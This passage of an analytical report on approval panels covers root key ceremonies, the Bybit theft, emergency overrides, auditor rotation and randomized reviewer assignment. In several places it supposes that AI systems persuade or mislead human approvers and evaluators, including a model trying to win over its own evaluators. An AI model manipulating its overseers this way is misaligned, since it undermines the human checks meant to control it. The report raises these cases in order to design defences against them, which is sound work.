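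IANA chooses representatives from applicants, not at random. Its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for the broadest cultural and geographic diversity that the other criteria allow, and those include an understanding of the DNS and familiarity with internet standards and registries. The representatives therefore come from different countries but from much the same profession, and a technical argument that convinced one might well convince others.

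Cryptographic officers may have to retire after five years, but IANA retires at most one for length of service at each ceremony so that the others can pass on what they know. Eleven of the current 14 officers started in 2022 or later. Recovery share holders have no term limit, and three of the seven have served since 2010. IANA publishes the names of both groups, so an attacker has years to approach them.

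### Odds of one in a million

IANA calculates that the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key is less than one in a million if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. In a rough version of the calculation, at least three of seven cryptographic officers would be dishonest 0.38 percent of the time. The two safe controllers come from separate pairs, and both pairs would include a dishonest member 0.95 percent of the time. If there is one administrator and one witness, both would be dishonest 0.25 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives about one in 11 million.

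The 5 percent figure is an assumption about dishonesty, and persuasion could affect many more people. If half of the trusted people were persuaded, the same calculation would give 11 percent. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which would not be true if one false belief reached everyone.

### A broken safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, one of the safes would not open. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. Kim Davies (2020), who heads IANA, reports in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off some of the lock's anti-burglary mechanisms. The staff worried that the representatives would have to fly home before the safe was open.

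The ceremony took place four days late. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) had told users that the signing service would continue without interruption. The participants were preparing signatures for April to June, so they still had about six weeks before those signatures were needed.

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on April 23, but the COVID-19 pandemic had stopped most international travel. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* expects representatives to be able to reach an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after its announcement, which they cannot do when borders are closed. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without new signatures, DNS lookups would fail around the world from July.

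ICANN considered using only officers who lived in the United States. Culpeper had three such officers, exactly the number required, but only two were free on April 23. Even on a date that suited all three, one illness would have left too few. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of arriving, the chance of all three arriving would have been 73 percent. The last resort was to stop signing the root zone, which risked widespread outages.

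ICANN instead held the ceremony in El Segundo with seven people in the room, all ICANN or IANA staff. Four of the seven officers each sent their credentials to a different staff member, who stood in for them. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. The participants produced nine months of signatures instead of three, and IANA kept the later ones to release quarterly.

On a mailing list, Myasoedov had objected that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN's board acknowledged the risk to trust, and its staff consulted the representatives and an outside auditor before going ahead. The exception lasted beyond that ceremony. Pavez announced that seven local staff would also perform the February 2021 ceremony (*KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*, 2020), and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 43* (2021) records minimal attendance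 in October 2021, 18 months after the first exception.

Davies called dispersing roles around the world "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat. The four-day delay did no harm because IANA had worked well ahead of its deadline. The closed borders were a harder problem, and ICANN kept to its schedule by giving up much of the separation between approvers. The officers had agreed to the plan, but once they handed over their credentials, they could object only over a video link.

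Nothing in these records suggests that anyone misused the key. Still, an attacker who convinced ICANN's managers that an emergency required a staff-only ceremony would have had fewer independent people to persuade. Davies notes that ICANN had not clearly defined beforehand when such a ceremony was justified. An agency could define this in advance and name stand-ins from other institutions instead of relying on its own staff.

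### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.46 billion on February 21, 2025, in the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that its money was in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction.

The attackers began with Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the security firm Sygnia found the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted code designed specifically for Bybit's signers. The code changed the web page where the signers reviewed transactions so that it showed a routine transfer out of offline storage, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

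Each signer also had a separate way to check the transaction. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, the signers approved it without verifying its full details on a hardware signing device. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

The signatures were genuine and came from different people signing the same transaction, so they would have passed the signature and identity checks in Schrock's draft. Requiring three signers gave Bybit almost no extra protection, because the attackers had to falsify only one page.

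The hardware check could have made the signers more independent. If each had independently had a 50 percent chance of checking the device and noticing the discrepancy, there would have been an 88 percent chance that at least one of the three refused. But colleagues often share habits, and if everyone in an office routinely trusts the web page, adding more signers and devices will achieve little.

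The thieves deceived Bybit's signers rather than persuading them that giving away the money was right. The theft is therefore strong evidence that a shared display is dangerous, but it does not show how well several people would resist a bad argument.

### Different people with the same information

Choosing approvers with different nationalities or employers protects a panel only if it also leads them to different information. Recruiting Bybit's signers from 17 countries would not have prevented the theft if they had all used the same web page.

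The people at a root key ceremony also share information because they follow one script in one room and use the same equipment. They are partly protected by others who can check the work separately. IANA publishes the script and software and streams the ceremony, and outside auditors examine the records. Sealed, numbered bags show whether anyone has touched the equipment between ceremonies.

Davies explains that IANA can also replace the key if it detects misuse, so the design mainly guards against undetected access. By contrast, nobody could simply cancel the Bybit transaction, and investigators had recovered or frozen only about $40 million when Communications of the ACM published its article. An independent check on an irreversible action therefore has to happen before the action is taken.

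### Separate displays, briefings and contacts

An approval office can reduce its dependence on one display by having at least one approver view each request on a different system, with software from a different supplier. NIST applies this principle to redundant security filters. The second system should read the command the computer will carry out, because if it only copies the first system's description, a false description would appear on both.

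Better identity checks would not solve this problem, because Bybit's authorized signers were looking at the wrong transaction. Communications of the ACM gives secure key storage and passwordless login as examples of stronger approval methods, but these mainly establish who is signing.

Officers can still receive the same misleading explanation on separate displays. The archive agency could have the requester brief one officer and the custodian brief another, and give the third only the original records. Each officer would write down a provisional decision before comparing what they had received. If the requester falsely claimed that a second copy exists, the custodian's account might then contradict the claim. The arrangement would fail if the custodian had relied on the requester for that information.

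Approvers can also confirm a request through a second route, such as a telephone number from their own directory. IANA similarly accepts new working keys from Verisign only if they are traceable to the last set or recognized Verisign representatives confirm them through a separate channel. An officer who called the administrator who had supposedly requested an erasure might discover that someone had forged or altered the request. The call would not help if an AI system had persuaded the administrator that the archive should be erased, because the administrator would sincerely confirm the request.

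### Officers who consult AI assistants

If every officer asks the same AI assistant to summarize a request, it can mislead them all, as Bybit's web page did. Giving officers assistants from different companies protects them only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

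Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Replacing older assistants with better ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the assistants share.

An approver usually chooses between yes and no, so how often models are wrong together matters more than which wrong answer they choose. The programming experiments by Nogueira, Ron and their colleagues measured this more directly, and different models' programs often failed together. None of these studies tested models on approval requests.

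Suppose an assistant wrongly endorses 5 percent of harmful requests, and an officer follows its advice 80 percent of the time and otherwise refuses. Each officer then wrongly approves 4 percent of harmful requests. Suppose also that an officer without an assistant makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the others. These are the chances that all three officers approve a harmful request:

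| Assistants used by the three officers | Chance that all three approve |
|---|---|
| The same assistant for everyone | 2.6% |
| Three assistants, with both others wrong in 20% of cases where the first is wrong | 0.5% |
| The same assistant for two officers and none for the third | 0.13% |
| Three assistants with independent errors | 0.006% |

In this example, having one officer work without an assistant is safer than buying three similar assistants. The advantage disappears if the unaided officer approves more than 16 percent of harmful requests, which could happen if the files were too long or technical to read alone. An agency could test its officers with and without assistance before deciding.

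Even if the assistants are separate, all three may repeat a convincing false claim from the requester's report, so one officer should still work from the original records.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In late 2026, several proposals would have brought outsiders into decisions about advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

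The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make the regulator an approver in the sense used here. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

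Government evaluators would have a different employer from the staff whose work they checked, so an AI company could not fire them for an unwelcome report or reward them with a promotion. The pollution auditors in Gujarat lacked that protection before the reforms. AI evaluators would also need to run their own tests, as the independent engineers in Gujarat did.

Working inside the company could make evaluators better informed, but it would also expose them to the same arguments as its employees. They would read the company's internal reports and hear its engineers' explanations. They might also use its AI models at work, and would probably talk to the model they were evaluating, which could try to persuade them directly.

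The regulator's officials would be further from the company, but they could depend on the same evidence if they relied on the evaluators' reports. The company's executives, the evaluators and the regulator might then all approve a model because of one misleading test result, and these institutions would have the same weakness as Bybit's three signers.

Amodei's proposed wait would allow time for further tests, but might be too short for persuasion to wear off. At the rough rate of fading estimated earlier from Hackenburg's experiments, 57 to 68 percent of the effect would remain after two to three months, even if the evaluators stopped talking to the model.

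The root key rules suggest a stricter separation. People who help control the root key cannot help control Verisign's working keys, and auditors cannot help control either. A regulator could likewise keep a second group of evaluators outside the company. This group would receive the model's raw test results, run its own tests without the company's AI assistants, and submit its findings before reading the internal group's report.

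## Access logs and case reports on emergency overrides

Approvers from separate institutions take longer to assemble, as ICANN found when the pandemic closed borders in 2020. Some decisions can't wait for them. If a patient is unconscious or thieves are emptying an account, refusing to act is no longer the safe choice. Almost every approval system therefore has an emergency override.

### How an override limits a panel's protection

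Suppose a panel wrongly approves a harmful request with probability f, and an attacker can get the same action carried out through the override with probability q. If the two are independent, the total chance of failure is

q + (1 − q)f

This is never less than q, even when the two are not independent, because the attacker succeeds whenever the override works.

In the archive example, a panel of three independent officers fails one time in a thousand. Suppose the agency also lets a single duty officer erase records in an emergency, perhaps to keep them from an intruder. If that officer errs one time in ten, like each officer on the panel, the total chance of failure rises to 10.09 percent. Adding a fourth officer to the panel would lower it only to 10.01 percent.

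The risk is greater still if anyone in the pool can use the override. If a false alarm reaches all twelve officers and has an independent 10 percent chance of misleading each one, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one will act on it. Requiring two officers reduces that chance to 34 percent if any two of the twelve can act, and to 1 percent if only the two on duty can. Enlarging the pool therefore makes such an override less safe, even though it helps protect a panel drawn by lot.

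An emergency also gives people a reason to skip other defenses. An officer who believes an intruder is already copying the files will not wait two weeks, or write down a provisional decision and compare it with a colleague's.

### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals log emergency access to patient records, which shows how often people use an override once they have one. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that clinicians need emergency access because care is often unpredictable and, in a crisis, having the information matters more than privacy. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual safeguards. The clinician must give a reason, the system records the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

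Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on emergency overrides. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of ways to monitor hospital staff, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 percent of users had authorized their own access, opening about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

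Most of these uses may have been legitimate, since the ordinary rules did not fit the work. But when nearly half the users rely on an override, reviewers can no longer treat its use as a sign that something is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 emergency accesses were improper. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each access would need more than two working years to check all 50,000. A random sample of 500 would include none of the improper ones about 60 percent of the time.

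A clinician who had been talked into opening a record would believe the reason they gave, so a reviewer would have to check that reason against independent facts, such as whether the patient was in the hospital that day.

The logs date from 2006, and hospitals may use emergency access less often now. Later sources contain more about what hospitals should do than about how often staff use the override. In *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, tells all care providers to check their logs systematically, but this requirement is not evidence that the checks catch misuse.

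*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, recommends fitting the ordinary access rules more closely to how staff actually provide care. If those rules covered most routine cases, staff would need the override less often and reviewers could examine each use properly. An approval office could likewise study why people use its override and create normal procedures for the common reasons.

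### A council of twelve that can act at once

An override doesn't have to put one person in charge. Arbitrum One is a network for cryptocurrency transactions that runs on top of Ethereum, a larger network. Holders of its ARB token govern it by voting, and together they form the Arbitrum DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization. Under Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a change to the network's software normally takes at least 42 days. A Security Council of 12 people can make the same change immediately, under these rules:

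- Nine of the 12 must approve.
- They may act only in a "true security emergency", and must later publish a full report explaining why the action was justified.
- Members serve in two groups of six, which token holders elect at different times. A random draw decided who was in each of the first two groups.
- As a matter of best practice, no more than three should come from one organization. It takes four refusals to block an action, so three colleagues could neither force one through nor stop one by themselves.
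- Nine members can vote to remove another. Token holders can also remove a member, by a five-sixths majority with enough turnout.

This override is faster than the normal route but still needs many people. If a false alarm had a 50 percent chance of misleading each member independently, it would mislead at least nine of the 12 about 7 percent of the time. If three officers had to agree unanimously instead, it would mislead all three 12.5 percent of the time.

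The members' judgments are unlikely to be independent, though. In the recent cases for which the Arbitrum Foundation has published a timeline, they learned of the problem together, through the messaging app Signal. They also share a profession. The 2025 list includes people from L2Beat, Immunefi, Certora, OpenZeppelin and Gauntlet, which all work on the risks or security of blockchain software.

The council also now rotates more slowly. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council* records a vote in August 2026 to lengthen terms from one year to two, starting with the members elected in March 2026. Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP*, had proposed the longer terms because elections every six months were wearing out voters and candidates.

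The earlier model of rotation, which assumes that 5 percent of serving members are won over each month and that replacements are uncompromised, gives a rough estimate of how much longer terms add to the risk. The council is most vulnerable just before an election, when one group has served a full term and the other half of one. The chance that at least nine of the 12 members are compromised at that point is 0.5 percent with one-year terms and 17 percent with two-year terms. Reelection would raise both figures, and the Arbitrum Foundation reported that the March 2026 winners included a sitting member, a co-founder of L2Beat.

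### Arbitrum's emergency actions in 2025 and 2026

The council can act within hours. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a bug that could have left the network's computers with conflicting records. The foundation alerted the council at 12:23 p.m. on October 13, 2025, and 11 of its 12 members were available to join a call. Arbitrum's contributors sent them a proposed fix at 1:48 p.m. Members checked it independently, and the fix took effect at 2:30 p.m.

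In May 2026 the council had more time. Someone had found a flaw that would have let anyone stop the DAO from carrying out major decisions. According to the foundation's notice of May 24, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a message exploiting the flaw would have had to wait in a queue for seven days, during which the council could step in. The council took almost three days from the first alert, though its members signed within 40 minutes of receiving the finished transaction. The fix blocked only one specific instruction. An agency can similarly delay every dangerous action, so that there is time for checking in a real emergency.

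In April 2026 the council also used its power to seize 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, stolen from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) puts the whole theft at $292 million. The council briefly added a function to Arbitrum's software that let it impersonate the ether's holder, used it to send the ether to a frozen address, and then removed the function. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

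Most commenters replying to the announcement, Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), supported the freeze, but several asked what would prevent misuse. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the method could impersonate any address, so nothing confined it to recovering stolen money. Another commenter objected that the council had no published criteria for using this power. The constitution requires a true emergency, but enforcing that rule depends on nine members recognizing a false one.

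The council froze more money, 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, on October 29, 2026, after a theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance asked the DAO to return it, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by December 2 the vote had enough support to be valid. Voting was due to close on December 4, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. Even if the vote passed, Binance would wait nearly eight weeks from the freeze to get the money, or longer if a court order blocked its return.

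A mistaken freeze would deprive an innocent owner of money for weeks, but a mistaken payment to a thief might be permanent, which is a good reason to freeze funds quickly and release them slowly. These cases are decent evidence that a mixed group of 12 can respond within hours. They are weak evidence about whether such a group can resist persuasion, because none of them involved a known attempt to mislead the council.

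### A council that can only cancel

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) gives readable names to cryptocurrency addresses, and its token holders govern it as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Its treasury is large relative to the number of holders who vote, so an attacker might gain enough votes to take the money. ENS DAO's *Security Council* describes a body that can cancel harmful proposals in an emergency but cannot propose or amend anything.

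ENS's suggested threshold is four of eight signers, which the ENS DAO presents as a balance between speed and the risk that attackers compromise a few of them. If a false alarm had an even chance of misleading each signer independently, it would mislead at least four of them 64 percent of the time. Arbitrum's council could not safely accept that rate, but a mistake at ENS would only stop a proposal that token holders could put forward again.

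Even a power only to block decisions can cause lasting trouble. The ENS DAO acknowledges that an attacker who controlled the whole council could cancel every decision, including one to abolish the council. To limit this risk, the DAO lets anyone remove the council's power after two years. The attacker could paralyze ENS until then but could not use the council to take the treasury.

### Surveillance before a court order

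American surveillance law limits emergency overrides with a deadline and a later decision by a judge. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorize electronic surveillance without a court order after determining that there is an emergency and that the facts would justify an order. The attorney general must notify a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The limit was 24 hours when Congress passed the law in 1978.

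Without a court order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the court refuses to issue one, or after seven days, whichever comes first. If the court refuses, the government cannot use the results as evidence in legal proceedings. It also cannot use or share information about Americans without their consent, unless the attorney general approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

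A judge who has not taken part in the emergency may notice what a hurried official missed. But the judge normally hears only the government's side, so one false report could mislead both the judge and the official. By the time a judge refuses approval, officials have already heard the conversations, and they will still know what was said even if the court restricts how they use it.

### Overrides for actions that nobody can reverse

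Most of these safeguards limit harm after an override has begun, so they depend on there being something left to save.

| Safeguard | If the harm can be undone | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Ends wrongful access or a wrongful freeze | Useless once the action is complete |
| Automatic notice to outsiders | Lets them demand a reversal | Helps only if the action waits for their reply |
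| Later review by different people | Can reverse the decision | Can deter or teach, but not repair |
| Limits on what the override can do | Reduce the damage | Work if software enforces them |
| Power to stop but not to start | Causes a delay | Works unless delay itself does permanent harm |

Notice and a short wait can work together. Suppose an emergency erasure must wait one hour while the system alerts ten people outside the agency, any of whom can cancel it. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of spotting the problem in time, at least one will do so 89 percent of the time. If the attacker has already persuaded eight of the ten, the figure falls to 36 percent.

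Public notice can be dangerous when the emergency is a security flaw, because it may reveal the flaw to attackers. Before an earlier upgrade, the Arbitrum Foundation shared an audit privately with the Security Council and promised to publish it afterwards. An agency could similarly alert a few outsiders who have agreed to confidentiality, but they would have to be people the attacker had not reached.

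A better protection for an action like erasing the archive is to leave it out of the override. The duty officer could disconnect the archive from the network or cancel a pending erasure, but not erase anything. An intruder would lose access just as quickly, and q in the formula would be zero for erasure, leaving only the panel's risk. A false alarm could still make the archive unavailable, so the disconnection should expire after a day unless a panel renews it.

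This does not work where waiting is as irreversible as acting. A doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies may give a fatal drug, so a hospital has to let someone open the record. It can still limit the override to what the emergency requires by letting the doctor read the record but not delete or export it. Where the emergency action is itself dangerous, several people on call from different institutions could decide together within hours, as Arbitrum's council does. At least one of them should check the alarm at its source rather than rely on the account everyone else received.

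## Studies of the cost in expertise, speed and accountability

Defenses such as rotation and random selection can slow down normal approvals, which already take long enough that emergency overrides exist. These defenses may also replace experts with people who know less, and people who serve briefly or vote in secret may never have to answer for their decisions. Researchers have measured the loss of expertise fairly well but the delay much less, and the debate about accountability is mostly theoretical.

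### New mayors and school staff in Brazil

When a new party wins the mayor's office in a Brazilian town, it can replace many of the town's school staff. About 60 percent of headmasters in municipal schools are political appointees, and about a third of teachers work on contracts without job security. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) measured how a change of party affects pupils by comparing towns where the governing party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar.

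Test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in towns where the party had changed. A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. A 2018 draft of the paper, which covers the 2008 and 2012 elections, reports that a change of party raised the share of headmasters replaced within a year by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers replaced by 11 points.

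Staff turnover and test scores did not change in local schools that the town did not run, so the upheaval among municipal staff probably caused the drop in scores, rather than some wider problem in the town. Spending on education did not fall either. After a change of party, headmasters had less experience and teachers had less education, but this explained only part of the drop. Staff also reported less training and less collaboration with colleagues. Breaking up a team that works well may therefore do harm even when the replacements are equally qualified.

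Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian results but found no effect on test scores when he applied the same method to Chile. Large-scale replacement therefore does not always lower quality.

An agency that rotated its approvers would plan the changes and not choose replacements by party loyalty. The Brazilian results are therefore a better guide to the cost of suddenly replacing a whole office than to the cost of orderly rotation.

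### Audit partners who must leave after five years

American audits provide a test of orderly rotation. The partner who leads a public company's audit and a second partner who reviews the work must each step down after five years and stay away from that client for the next five. Supporters of rotation hoped that new partners would take a fresh look at the accounts, while critics feared that quality would suffer as they learned the client's business.

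Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential records from the US audit regulator to test whether audit quality declines during a partner's term and whether a new partner's fresh look improves it. They found no average decline and little benefit from a fresh look. Their 2017 working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, covers 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and includes 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62 percent of them mandatory.

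The researchers compared audits of the same client in different years of a partner's term, looking for signs of poor quality such as faults that inspectors found and unusually large accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can manipulate. They detected no change in accruals, though their test could have picked up one as small as 0.07 percent of a company's assets per year of the partner's term. The only measure that changed was how often companies announced corrections to past accounts, which they did in 6 percent of years on average. That rate fell by about half a percentage point with each year of a partner's term, so new partners may catch a few of their predecessors' mistakes.

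Audit firms worked to keep quality steady when partners rotated. An audit took about 2.2 percent more hours in a new partner's first year than in the third, while the client paid 1.4 percent less. At large clients, incoming partners also seem to have shadowed outgoing ones before the handover, since total partner hours there were almost 4 percent higher in the last year of a term than in the third.

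Shadowing preserves the kind of knowledge about clients that was lost at the Chilean bank when a loan officer fell ill. It may also have taught newcomers to see the client as their predecessors did, which would explain why they brought so little fresh scrutiny. An approval office could let newcomers shadow their predecessors on closed cases but have them judge pending requests alone.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) describes a study of 171 mandatory rotations that found no improvement afterwards and some evidence of more misstatements. The researchers cautioned that misstatements were rare and the sample was small. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* finds that fees rose after rotation, the opposite of what Gipper and colleagues found.

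Replacing the whole audit firm is more disruptive. TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024) describes a US government survey in which 79 percent of the large audit firms and companies that responded said that changing firms raised the risk of an audit failure in the early years. Nearly all the large audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20 percent.

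The working paper by Gipper and colleagues includes 431 changes of audit firm. It estimates that a new firm's first audit took about 9 percent more hours than an audit by a new partner from the existing firm. Inspectors who examined these first audits were also about 14 percentage points more likely to find a fault. Companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, so the change may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agency would probably lose more knowledge by moving a request to another institution than by replacing one officer.

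These studies show that orderly rotation need not harm routine work. But an approver's most important task is to refuse a rare harmful request, and none of the studies measured how well newcomers resist persuasion.

### Capping the chance that a reviewer gets a paper

Random selection can also pass over the people who know most about a request. Computer science conferences face this problem when they assign papers to reviewers. Their software usually scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, then chooses the assignment with the highest total score. The scores depend partly on which papers reviewers say they want, so a reviewer who has promised a friend a good review can try to get the friend's paper.

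*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used data from ICLR 2018, an AI conference, to simulate reviewers misstating their preferences to get a particular paper. A paper's eighth-best-matched reviewer was never assigned it when honest, but was certain to get it by misstating preferences. The 100th-best match had a better than one-in-four chance of getting it the same way.

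Their remedy caps the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. It has two steps:

1. The software chooses a probability for every pairing, so as to make the expected total match score as high as possible. No probability may exceed the cap. If each paper needs three reviewers, its probabilities must add up to three, and no reviewer's expected number of papers may exceed the limit.
2. The software then draws an actual assignment that respects those probabilities. It repeatedly finds a loop of undecided pairings and shifts probability around it until at least one pairing becomes certain or impossible. It chooses the direction of each shift at random, with odds that keep every pairing's overall probability unchanged.

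To see how much the cap reduces a panel's expertise, suppose the archive agency scores its twelve officers on their knowledge of the records in a request. Three officers score 10, three score 8 and six score 4. The agency needs a panel of three with the highest expected total score.

| Highest chance that any one officer serves | Expected total score | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
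| 100% | 30 | 100% |
| 50% | 27 | 90% |
| 33% | 22 | 73% |
| 25% | 19.5 | 65% |

A 50 percent cap reduces expertise only slightly because the next three officers are nearly as good as the best three. Lower caps bring in officers who know much less.

Jecmen and colleagues capped the probability of assigning any given reviewer to a given paper, testing caps from 10 to 100 percent on data from four conferences. On the ICLR data, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a 50 percent cap kept 90.8 percent of the best possible match score. Stricter caps lowered the score further. A 10 percent cap was impossible at a conference with only 24 reviewers, because each paper needed three reviewers and 24 probabilities of at most 10 percent add up to at most 2.4.

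The match score predicts how well a reviewer suits a paper, so a 9 percent lower score does not mean 9 percent more wrong decisions. Random assignment could help an agency measure the actual effect on decisions by letting it compare how officers with high and low scores decide similar requests. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that conferences could use randomness similarly, to compare methods of matching reviewers to papers.

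Capping each person's chance of serving doesn't by itself make the panel safe. In the example, the agency could meet the 50 percent cap by tossing a coin between the three best officers and the next three. An attacker who had compromised the best three would win half the time. Drawing three of those six officers by lot gives the same expected score, but the attacker would win one time in 20.

Jecmen and colleagues also tested a form of approver diversity, a rule against assigning two reviewers from the same group to one paper. With groups of 15 people and a 50 percent cap, the rule did not reduce match quality any further. With three groups of 811 people, it reduced match quality by 0.9 percent. The researchers formed the groups at random because the data did not include reviewers' institutions. Real colleagues often share a specialty, so separating them could reduce match quality more.

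Xu and colleagues report that AAAI, another large AI conference, had used the capped method in several years by 2023. OpenReview, a widely used system for managing conferences, also offers it. Xu and colleagues propose a refinement that spreads the probabilities more evenly among equally good reviewers, which adds unpredictability with little or no loss of quality. As with other lotteries, neither method helps once a persuader has won over most of the pool.

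### Waiting for the slowest approver

When every approver must agree, the slowest one determines how long approval takes. Suppose each officer takes two days on average to answer, independently of the others, and an officer who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so at any moment. If all k officers start at once, the average wait for the last answer is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) days

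| Officers who must answer | Average wait | Time by which 95% of panels have finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 days | 6.0 days |
| 3 | 3.7 days | 8.2 days |
| 5 | 4.6 days | 9.2 days |
| 10 | 5.9 days | 10.6 days |

When officers are asked at the same time, each additional officer adds less delay than the one before. Asking them one after another takes much longer, an average of six days for three officers and 20 days for ten. Having officers decide privately and simultaneously therefore saves time and also keeps them from copying one another.

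An agency could also send the request to five officers and use the first three answers, which would cut the average wait to 1.6 days. If each officer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being misled, and misled officers answer no faster than others, all three would wrongly approve 0.1 percent of the time. If misled officers always answered first, the rate would rise to 0.86 percent, because misleading any three of the five would be enough. Choosing the three officers by lot and replacing only those who miss a deadline would reduce this risk.

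There is less evidence about delays in practice. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* finds that companies waited significantly longer for their audit reports just after a mandatory rotation. This shows that a newcomer can slow a decision, but it doesn't measure how much time a larger panel adds.

Availability can matter more than the number of approvers. Arbitrum's council has gathered nine approvals within hours, while vacancies have kept the Federal Election Commission from gathering the four it needs. A panel with an even number of members can also deadlock when it must act, as election boards have after tied votes.

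### Whether people chosen by lot can answer for their decisions

Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, object that voters could neither re-elect nor remove legislators chosen by lot. These legislators would leave office however well they performed, and a company could reward helpful ones with well-paid jobs afterwards. Elected officials can receive such offers too, but they risk losing the next election if they serve a donor too openly.

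*A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) points out that even if members voted in secret, lobbyists could still reward those who argued for the lobbyists' positions in public debates.

Landa and Pevnick also doubt that punishing members for bad decisions would work. Cautious people would decline to serve, leaving a group that no longer resembled the public. Compulsory service could prevent this, but they think it would restrict people's freedom too much. Short terms also make members depend on permanent staff, who know more than they do and can delay unwelcome changes until the members leave. Longer terms would reduce this dependence but give outsiders more time to win members over.

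In Landa and Pevnick's summary, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that an assembly chosen by lot asks everyone else to defer to decisions they must live with, although they cannot tell whether they could accept the assembly's reasons.

Alexander Guerrero replies that elections do not hold officials to account very well either. In a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, he describes elected officials as voters' agents and argues that this arrangement has broken down because voters know too little about what officials do to reward or punish them sensibly. This leaves officials free to serve powerful interests. Guerrero (2025), in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, says that wealthy donors' interests dominate both main American parties. Members chosen by lot would not need donors to win their seats.

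Landa and Pevnick agree that elections are a crude form of control, since voters must judge years of decisions on many issues with a single vote. But removing campaign donations would not stop companies from offering officials jobs later. Guerrero has proposed safeguards against such offers, and Boston Review's *Lottocracy* responds that those safeguards might protect elected legislators just as well.

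Guerrero also argued in 2014 that advertising would have less influence on people chosen by lot. An advertisement can make a candidate seem likable, but it gives an ordinary person little guidance on how to write a law. Landa and Pevnick answer that wealthy groups could promote whole ideologies instead. AI persuasion weakens Guerrero's argument further, because a conversation with an AI can give detailed guidance on a specific decision.

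### Holding an approval panel to account

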